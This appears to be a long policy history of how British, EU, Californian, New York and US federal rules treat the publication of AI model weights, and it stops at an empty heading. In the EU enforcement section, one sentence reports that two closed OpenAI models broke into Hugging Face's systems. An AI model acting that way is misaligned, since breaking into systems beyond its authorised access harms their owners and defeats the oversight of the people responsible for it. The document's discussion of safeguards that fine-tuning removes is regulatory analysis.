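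The House of Lords debated its committee's report on 21 November, while the bill was still unpublished. Earlier that month Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had told a Financial Times conference that legislation would follow in 2025. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. These changes would have addressed the committee's objection to relying on goodwill, but would not by themselves have restricted the publication of weights, because a duty to submit a model for testing does not include a duty to keep it private if it fails.

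In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill. They wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration, which had just revoked Biden's order, and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The change tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a much larger dispute between creative industries and technology companies over the use of copyrighted work to train models.

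By the end of 2025 the government had published no bill, even in draft, so it had never set out in legislation whether a dangerous test result should stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, continued to test models and measure how far open models trailed closed ones. When it examined Kimi K3 in 2026, the decision to publish the weights was still Moonshot AI's.

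## How the EU AI Act came to permit open release

The European Union's AI Act is the kind of binding law that Britain kept postponing. It puts duties on the developers of the most capable models but has no rule about who may hold a model's weights. Developers may publish the weights of even a very capable model if they have assessed the risks and reduced them enough. For some dangerous models, nothing reduces the risk enough once the weights are public, so the duties can have the same effect as a ban on publishing them.

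### Three positions on open models in 2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal would have set strict rules for a tool that screens job applicants, for example, but none for the model underneath it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended its version to general-purpose systems in December 2022. Neither version mentioned open-source development. While the European Parliament was working on its own text, chatbots built on large models reached the public, and Parliament decided to regulate the models directly.

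Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. They would also have had to design the model to stay safe and correctable throughout its life, which is hard to ensure once other people run copies on their own machines. Parliament exempted open-source AI components from much of the law but excluded foundation models from the exemption, so a developer that gave a model away would have had the same duties as one that sold access.

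Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by a European group that campaigns for digital openness, pointed out a contradiction in the draft of the Act that Parliament's committees had approved in May. Article 28b covered models under open-source licences, but under Recital 12b, putting open-source components on a public repository did not count as placing them on the market. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, cannot override its articles, so a developer that relied on Recital 12b would have taken a legal risk.

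Supporters of open source asked Parliament's negotiators for lighter duties. Creative Commons, the copyright-licensing organisation, argued in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) that merely making open-source software available in a public repository should not bring a developer under the Act. Stability AI welcomed the favourable recitals but warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the binding text could stifle small developers. Open Future proposed basic duties for every foundation model and further duties for models that companies deploy at scale or sell. It developed the idea in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (July 2023), a joint paper with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and two groups that build open models and datasets, EleutherAI and LAION.

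Open Future's dividing line would have matched developers' duties to what they can afford. It would have been a poor guide to the risk of misuse, since a model that nobody sells can be as dangerous as a commercial one.

In the autumn the governments and Parliament began to converge on tiers, with stricter duties for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy objected, under pressure from their domestic AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Euractiv (2023) obtained their joint paper, which called for codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Joining a code would be voluntary, but it would bind the companies that joined, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would also have to write model cards, short public descriptions of a model.

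The three governments argued, in a passage TechInformed quoted, that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from "the technology itself". This is reasonable for a recruitment tool, because the employer who uses it can obey a rule about hiring. The argument is weaker for a model that helps people make weapons, because someone planning an attack will not obey rules about use.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The table compares it with the two earlier positions.

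| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | The same for all foundation models | Model cards and a code of conduct | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, more for those with "systemic risk" |
| Open models | No exemption | No binding duties beyond those on other models | Exempt from some basic duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
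| Enforcement | Binding law | No sanctions at first | Binding law with fines |
| Rule that weights stay private | None | None | None |

The American licensing proposals of the same year were about whether developers should need permission to release a model. The European negotiators mostly argued about how much testing and paperwork to require of developers, and whether publishing a model's weights should exempt them from any of it.

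### The line at 10^25 operations

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Under Article 51, the strictest duties fall on models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that amount.

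The developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model with equivalent capabilities or impact in the class even if it used less compute. That power matters more as training requires less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model reached the threshold, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute and avoid the presumption. The Commission may change the threshold without a new law, and its page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". In an earlier explanation, the Commission said that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models and that only a handful of companies were building them.

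Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. Recital 112 calls this information especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, since compliance may be harder to ensure after release. EU legislators therefore understood that publication is irreversible, and they required early notice but did not impose a waiting period.

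### What an open licence exempts a developer from

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. To qualify, it must allow people to use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

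The exemption has a sensible basis, because outsiders can learn a lot about a published model by examining it. Recital 102 also credits open-source models with contributing to research and economic growth. But examining a model does not reveal what it was trained on, so developers must still provide the training summary.

The last sentence of the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore need full documentation even if its licence qualified. According to Recital 104, an open licence is not enough to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. The exclusion is also the clearest evidence that the Act permits open release of systemic-risk models, because it would be unnecessary if developers could not lawfully release them that way.

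The Act also settled whether its rules cover models released for free, which Parliament had left confused. Its definition of making a model available, as reproduced by Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, so it covers a company that posts weights for free as part of its business. A non-commercial volunteer group could argue that it is not covered, although few such groups can afford to train a model above the threshold.

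### The duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for models above the line. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks to the EU, including their sources
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

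None of these duties mentions hosted access, and no article requires the developer to get a regulator's permission before release. Article 53 is plainly written on the assumption that some systemic-risk models will have public weights. That is hard to reconcile with reading the cybersecurity duty as a requirement to keep weights secret, though someone could read it that way because publishing weights does little to protect them from theft.

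The duty to mitigate systemic risks is more likely to limit publication. Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence these risks. A developer that plans to publish a model must therefore assess the risks of altered versions that others could make. It should do much of this work before the model first goes on the market, because Recital 114 calls for evaluations particularly at that stage. The Act does not specify how far the developer must reduce a risk, and the EU left that to a code of practice.

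### How the Code of Practice treats weights

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Those responsible for safety and security worked on their part for nine months, according to a statement by the chairs. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 white paper on licensing. Model providers and other interested parties commented on successive drafts through a survey, workshops and working groups. The final text appeared in July 2025.

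The later drafts of the code of practice kept the exemption for open developers but did not widen it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted qualifying open models from the transparency rules. In the third draft, the exemption did not cover models with systemic risk, and the safety rules applied to all such models, open or closed. In 2023, Open Future had proposed lighter duties for open models outside large-scale or commercial use, but this did not become a separate tier.

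The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) accommodates open release in several places. Signatories must protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. They need not follow the chapter's security rules for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. They must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, which they may do by publishing the weights.

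Other provisions favour restricting access. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Examples of safeguards include limiting an API to vetted users and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The text therefore recommends staged release and structured access, but only as one of eight options.

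The Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. In July 2025 Meta, which had published the Llama models, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It refused to sign, but this did not exempt it from Article 55.

### A danger that only access controls can contain

The hypothetical model used earlier to compare the tiered-access designs is a useful test here. Its developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Suppose that filters and identity checks on a hosted version reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but a little fine-tuning defeats every safeguard built into the weights. The developer wants to publish the weights.

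The model is 20 times above the EU's training-compute threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not apply. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model and assess the danger. If the developer has signed the Code, it must always examine four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.

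Next, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must have set measurable tiers of risk in advance, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and explained what safeguards each tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin in case people get around those safeguards. A published version of this model fails because its developer can no longer apply the only safeguards that work.

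Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. If a developer found a model's risks acceptable only with filters and customer checks in place, it could release a hosted version but could not publish the weights until something changed, such as the development of a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. For such a model, the Code requires structured access, although it contains no general rule requiring it.

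The result should be similar for a developer that has not signed. Article 55 requires it to mitigate the risk, and by assumption only access controls do that. But the Act gives the developer more room to argue that training the model to refuse dangerous requests is sufficient mitigation, and the Commission would have to show that it is not.

Even a company that signs the Code defines acceptable risk for itself. It must justify its definition to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code sets no test score or probability of harm that would settle a disagreement. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions about whether to publish them. NTIA's advice in the United States and the British guide of 2023 also lacked such a threshold.

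The Code also relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that went on the market before the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk, and must create no materially different danger. These conditions limit the gradual rise in accepted risk that worries critics of marginal risk. The developer in this example would not benefit from the relaxed requirements unless an equally capable model had already been accepted as safe.

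The larger weakness is timing. A signatory must give the AI Office its report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. If the office agrees, the signatory can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The signatory does not need the office's approval to release the model, so thousands of people may already have downloaded an open model by the time officials read the report.

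### The guidelines of July 2025

The Commission also published guidelines on which models and companies the Act covers. Under these guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 would have met this test, but Meta's noncommercial licence would not have qualified it for the open-source exemption, because research-only licences do not count as open source under the guidelines.

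The Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who adapt a published model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is a reasonable way to protect small firms that fine-tune open models, but it means the Act's model rules do not apply to the person who makes a published model dangerous. The original developer therefore has to anticipate such changes before it publishes.

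### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the model rules for their first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small company's maximum fine could exceed its annual revenue. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

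Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can open talks first, and if the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission could use this power to keep a dangerous model's weights private if it learned of the planned release early enough. Its decision would apply only to that model and rest on evidence, and the developer could challenge it in court. A recall after publication would not reach copies on private computers.

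The first test of the new powers involved the two closed OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

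The AI Office's formal steps were more modest. On 24 August it sent its first requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

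*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Understaffing matters most for open models, because the office has to read a developer's notice, test the model and object before the weights are public.

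The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The consolidated text of the rules on general-purpose models still has the 10^25 threshold, the partial exemption for open models and the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

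## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. No version of the bill banned open weights, though critics often said it would end open release of powerful models. The first version did give developers duties that they could hardly have met after publishing a model's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September. California and New York have since passed laws that require disclosure but leave developers free to publish weights.

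### The first text

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and models likely to perform about as well.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

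- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage from an AI model that committed what would be crimes if a person did them
- other threats of similar severity.

The developer had to take into account abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. If it could still make the determination, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

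A developer that could not make the determination had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and all its "derivative models", which included any copy, altered or not, and any combination of the model with other software. Before release, the developer also needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model or a derivative to cause one of the listed harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

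The shutdown duty was the hardest to reconcile with open weights. It applied to computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which the bill defined as almost any individual or organisation. Read literally, the bill required developers to be able to shut down copies held by strangers. Wiener said he meant only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, but a company about to publish its weights could not have safely relied on his statement. In August 2024, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* still quoted a critic of the duty.

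SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' certificates, issue guidance and collect fees. The division could not have refused permission for a release, so the bill was not a licensing scheme. Developers would have assessed their own models, and the attorney general could have sued them if their assessments were poor.

### What the amendments changed

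An April version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the shutdown duty and the broad definition of a derivative. The changes that mattered to open developers came in June and August.

| | February | June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train |
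| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All copies and derivatives, read literally | Not those under a licence open to everyone | Only those the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned version becomes the fine-tuner's responsibility | Never | At a quarter of the original training compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the June exemption from shutdown applied to a model whose licence the developer had not granted "on a discretionary basis". An open licence fits that description because anyone may use it. The June fine-tuning test depended on the original model's training compute, which outsiders often don't know, so the original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to apply the test. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* summed up the rule as telling people the training compute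 "so we can divide by four". The fixed numbers adopted in August meant that fine-tuners no longer needed this information to apply the test.

The Legislature's final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* let a state agency revise the operation counts from 2027 but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. This would have mattered as computing became cheaper. The two tests for a covered model coincide at a price of

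$100 million ÷ 10^26 = $1 per 10^18 operations

At half that price, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have exempted larger and larger models, although many supporters of regulation wanted compute thresholds to fall over time.

By August 2024, SB 1047 no longer required anyone to be able to shut down a copy of a model on someone else's laptop. But operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. The state could therefore have had copies stopped only on large rented clusters.

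The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved changes to the compute thresholds. The attorney general would still have enforced the law, and developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026.

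The legal standard also became easier to meet. Earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" that a developer's safety plan would prevent catastrophe, while the final version required "reasonable care". The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which resembles a marginal risk test. Those other sources included smaller AI models but not other covered models, so a developer could not have excused its model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival.

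### A published model that a second firm alters

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A second firm fine-tunes the model to work as a laboratory assistant and removes its refusals. Someone then uses the altered version to make a biological weapon that kills many people.

| | First text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
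| Original developer | Had to prevent such use of derivatives with reasonable safeguards, unless it had made a reasonable safety determination | Had to test for the effects of later changes, take reasonable care, and not publish at an unreasonable risk |
| Second firm, spending $1 million | Almost nothing | Nothing as a developer |
| Second firm, spending $40 million on 4 × 10^25 operations | Almost nothing | The full duties of a developer, for its own version |

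Under the first text, the original developer's best defence would have been its safety determination. That defence would have failed if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, such as one that the maker of a comparable model had already identified. A court could have awarded damages to the victims and fined the developer up to 10 per cent of the model's non-labour development cost, or $20 million if computing was the only such cost. The second firm would have faced much less legal risk, because the duties before training and release fell on the original developer.

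Under the final text, the original developer would have complied, despite the deaths, if it had tested the model properly, taken reasonable care and left no unreasonable risk. If it had been careless, it would have faced a similar fine, based on the cost of computing, and damages with no fixed limit. The bill would also have voided any licence term that passed this liability to the second firm.

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the bill's supporters, explains that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no obligations. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, took this to mean that responsibility stays with the original model. But the final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million fits neither that definition nor the definition of a covered model.

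This looks like a drafting error. It probably would not have protected the original developer, which would have had to consider whether its model would "materially enable" a catastrophe and test for later changes, including the removal of safeguards. The bill was vetoed, so the question was never resolved.

### The case for and against the bill

AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best known in the field, and the Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Senator Scott Wiener argued that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm and then respond only by "wringing our hands". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, presented the bill as protection against attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime.

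Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that if Meta had to answer for versions whose refusals someone else had fine-tuned away, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. This was the argument that worried open developers most. Some supporters replied that the bill should work this way, because a company that cannot publish a model without an unreasonable risk of mass casualties should not publish it. Their position is consistent, but a court would decide what was unreasonable, perhaps years after the company had to choose whether to publish.

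Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to liability for downstream use and saw "little evidentiary basis" for the bill, as quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*. The bill's final text tied fines to computing costs and applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training or over $10 million on fine-tuning, so the post's claim that the fines would bankrupt any individual or small company is wrong about that version. Small firms had more reason to worry about losing access to models like Meta's, as they would have under the licensing proposals of 2023.

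The argument continued after the amendments, but the bill passed easily. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended version 30 to 9 in August. The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not act. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous.

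He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's point about small models is sound, and NTIA had made a similar one about biological design tools. But it is a better argument for a broader or better-aimed bill than for no bill. His second objection applies better to a hiring tool than to a model with published weights, because a developer that publishes the weights cannot know where people will use the model. He did not mention open weights, so the veto was not a ruling that developers should be free to publish them. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for stopping a bill it thought would stifle innovation.

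### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, and Wiener drew on the group's work for a new bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

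SB 53, the text of which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers.

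Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so a developer can publish them once the required documents are ready. It doesn't have to show that the risk is reasonable, and it can release the risk summary at the same time as the weights. The law requires security practices only for "unreleased" weights. In the example above, the second firm would have no duties as a frontier developer, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations.

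SB 53 can still make a company's own promise enforceable. If a company's framework rules out publishing a model above some level of risk, as a version of Meta's did, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing the model anyway. But the company can rewrite the framework and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so it could in principle publish the weights before explaining why it changed the rule.

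### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature came closer to limiting the publication of models in June 2025, when it passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The Act forbade large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Deployment again included making a model available for copying. Unlike SB 1047, the Act also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs.

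Unlike SB 1047, this text directly addressed criminals who misuse a model. The developer was liable for the harm they caused only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented it. The attorney general could have argued that hosting the model instead of publishing it was such a measure. A developer could have replied that a rare attack is not a "probable" consequence of publication.

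Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases, was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March, so the ban seems to have been in force in New York for about a week.

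The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the law closely follows SB 53, with a few important differences. Unlike SB 53, it requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing. A new state office may add reporting requirements later.

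| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes, for models the developer controls | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
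| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Both surviving laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Reporting is harder for developers of open models, who may learn little about what happened to an altered copy. Under Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), these developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when an unaffiliated party had modified the model. The reporting section of S. 8828 has no such clause.

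California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. Congress could also override both states' laws with federal rules, as some members want.

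## Export controls and federal review of new models, 2025 to 2026

While California and New York settled for disclosure laws, the federal government used export controls to limit who could have certain AI models. Export law already gives the Commerce Department wide powers, so officials did not wait for a new statute. In January 2025 the department issued a rule on the weights of closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. In June 2026 the department barred foreigners from using two models that Anthropic hosted. The review process that the White House completed that August covers the most capable closed American models and exempts open ones, nearly the reverse of what the 2023 proposals recommended.

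### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also introduced a control on model weights. The bureau feared that advanced models would help foreign armed forces, make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

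The control applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A company needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. Officials were to presume against granting one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, according to the text of the rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Companies based in the partner countries could use an exception if they kept the weights in a secure facility.

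The threshold could also rise by itself:

threshold = max(10^26, C)

where C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best one that anyone has published. If C reached 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence. This applied the idea of marginal risk, but it also meant that a Chinese developer could free American weights from control by publishing a better model.

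Hosted use stayed legal. Operators of approved data centres abroad could offer access to a controlled model through an API, but had to secure its weights in much the way Shevlane had recommended. They had to work out how much data each interface needed to send and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API. A closed model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 810 gigabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter requirement would have started at

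810 × 10^9 ÷ (15.8 × 10^6) ≈ 51,000 bytes per second

### Why the rule left published weights alone

The Biden administration stated in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule "does not in any way inhibit the publication of model weights". Commerce judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticises that judgement. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests that the rule also left open weights unrestricted because California's SB 1047 had provoked a backlash by including open models.

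There was also a legal obstacle, because US export regulations generally exclude information and software already available to the public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the events of 2026, traces this exclusion to the First Amendment value of free access to information. US sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials".

The exclusion depends on whether something is public, regardless of how dangerous it is. Under the Diffusion rule, a company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights privately to one foreign laboratory, but it could have posted the same weights online without a licence. Weights given only to vetted researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA in 2023, would probably not have counted as published, and each transfer abroad could have required a licence. Export law therefore made full publication easier than this more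 cautious kind of release.

Congress wrote the exception in sanctions law, but the exclusion in export law is part of Commerce's own regulations, so the department could try to narrow it. It would then probably face a First Amendment challenge. Even a narrower exclusion would not affect copies already abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still be useful after publication, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

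### The rule's withdrawal and the AI Action Plan

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that Commerce promised a replacement. The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The control on weights therefore never had practical effect.

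In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which made support for open models federal policy. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government to monitor such models. The plan leaves developers to decide whether to publish a model, but asks the government to create favourable conditions, partly by improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The administration favours open models because small firms can use them without depending on a closed provider, and because American models could become global standards. The plan also asks CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

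### The order of 2 June 2026

The next federal measure was about hacking. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". The tests are classified. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary process with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
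- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

This is a staged release in which the government gets access first. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not mention open weights. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or prior approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before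 deployment.

### Eighteen days of control over hosted models

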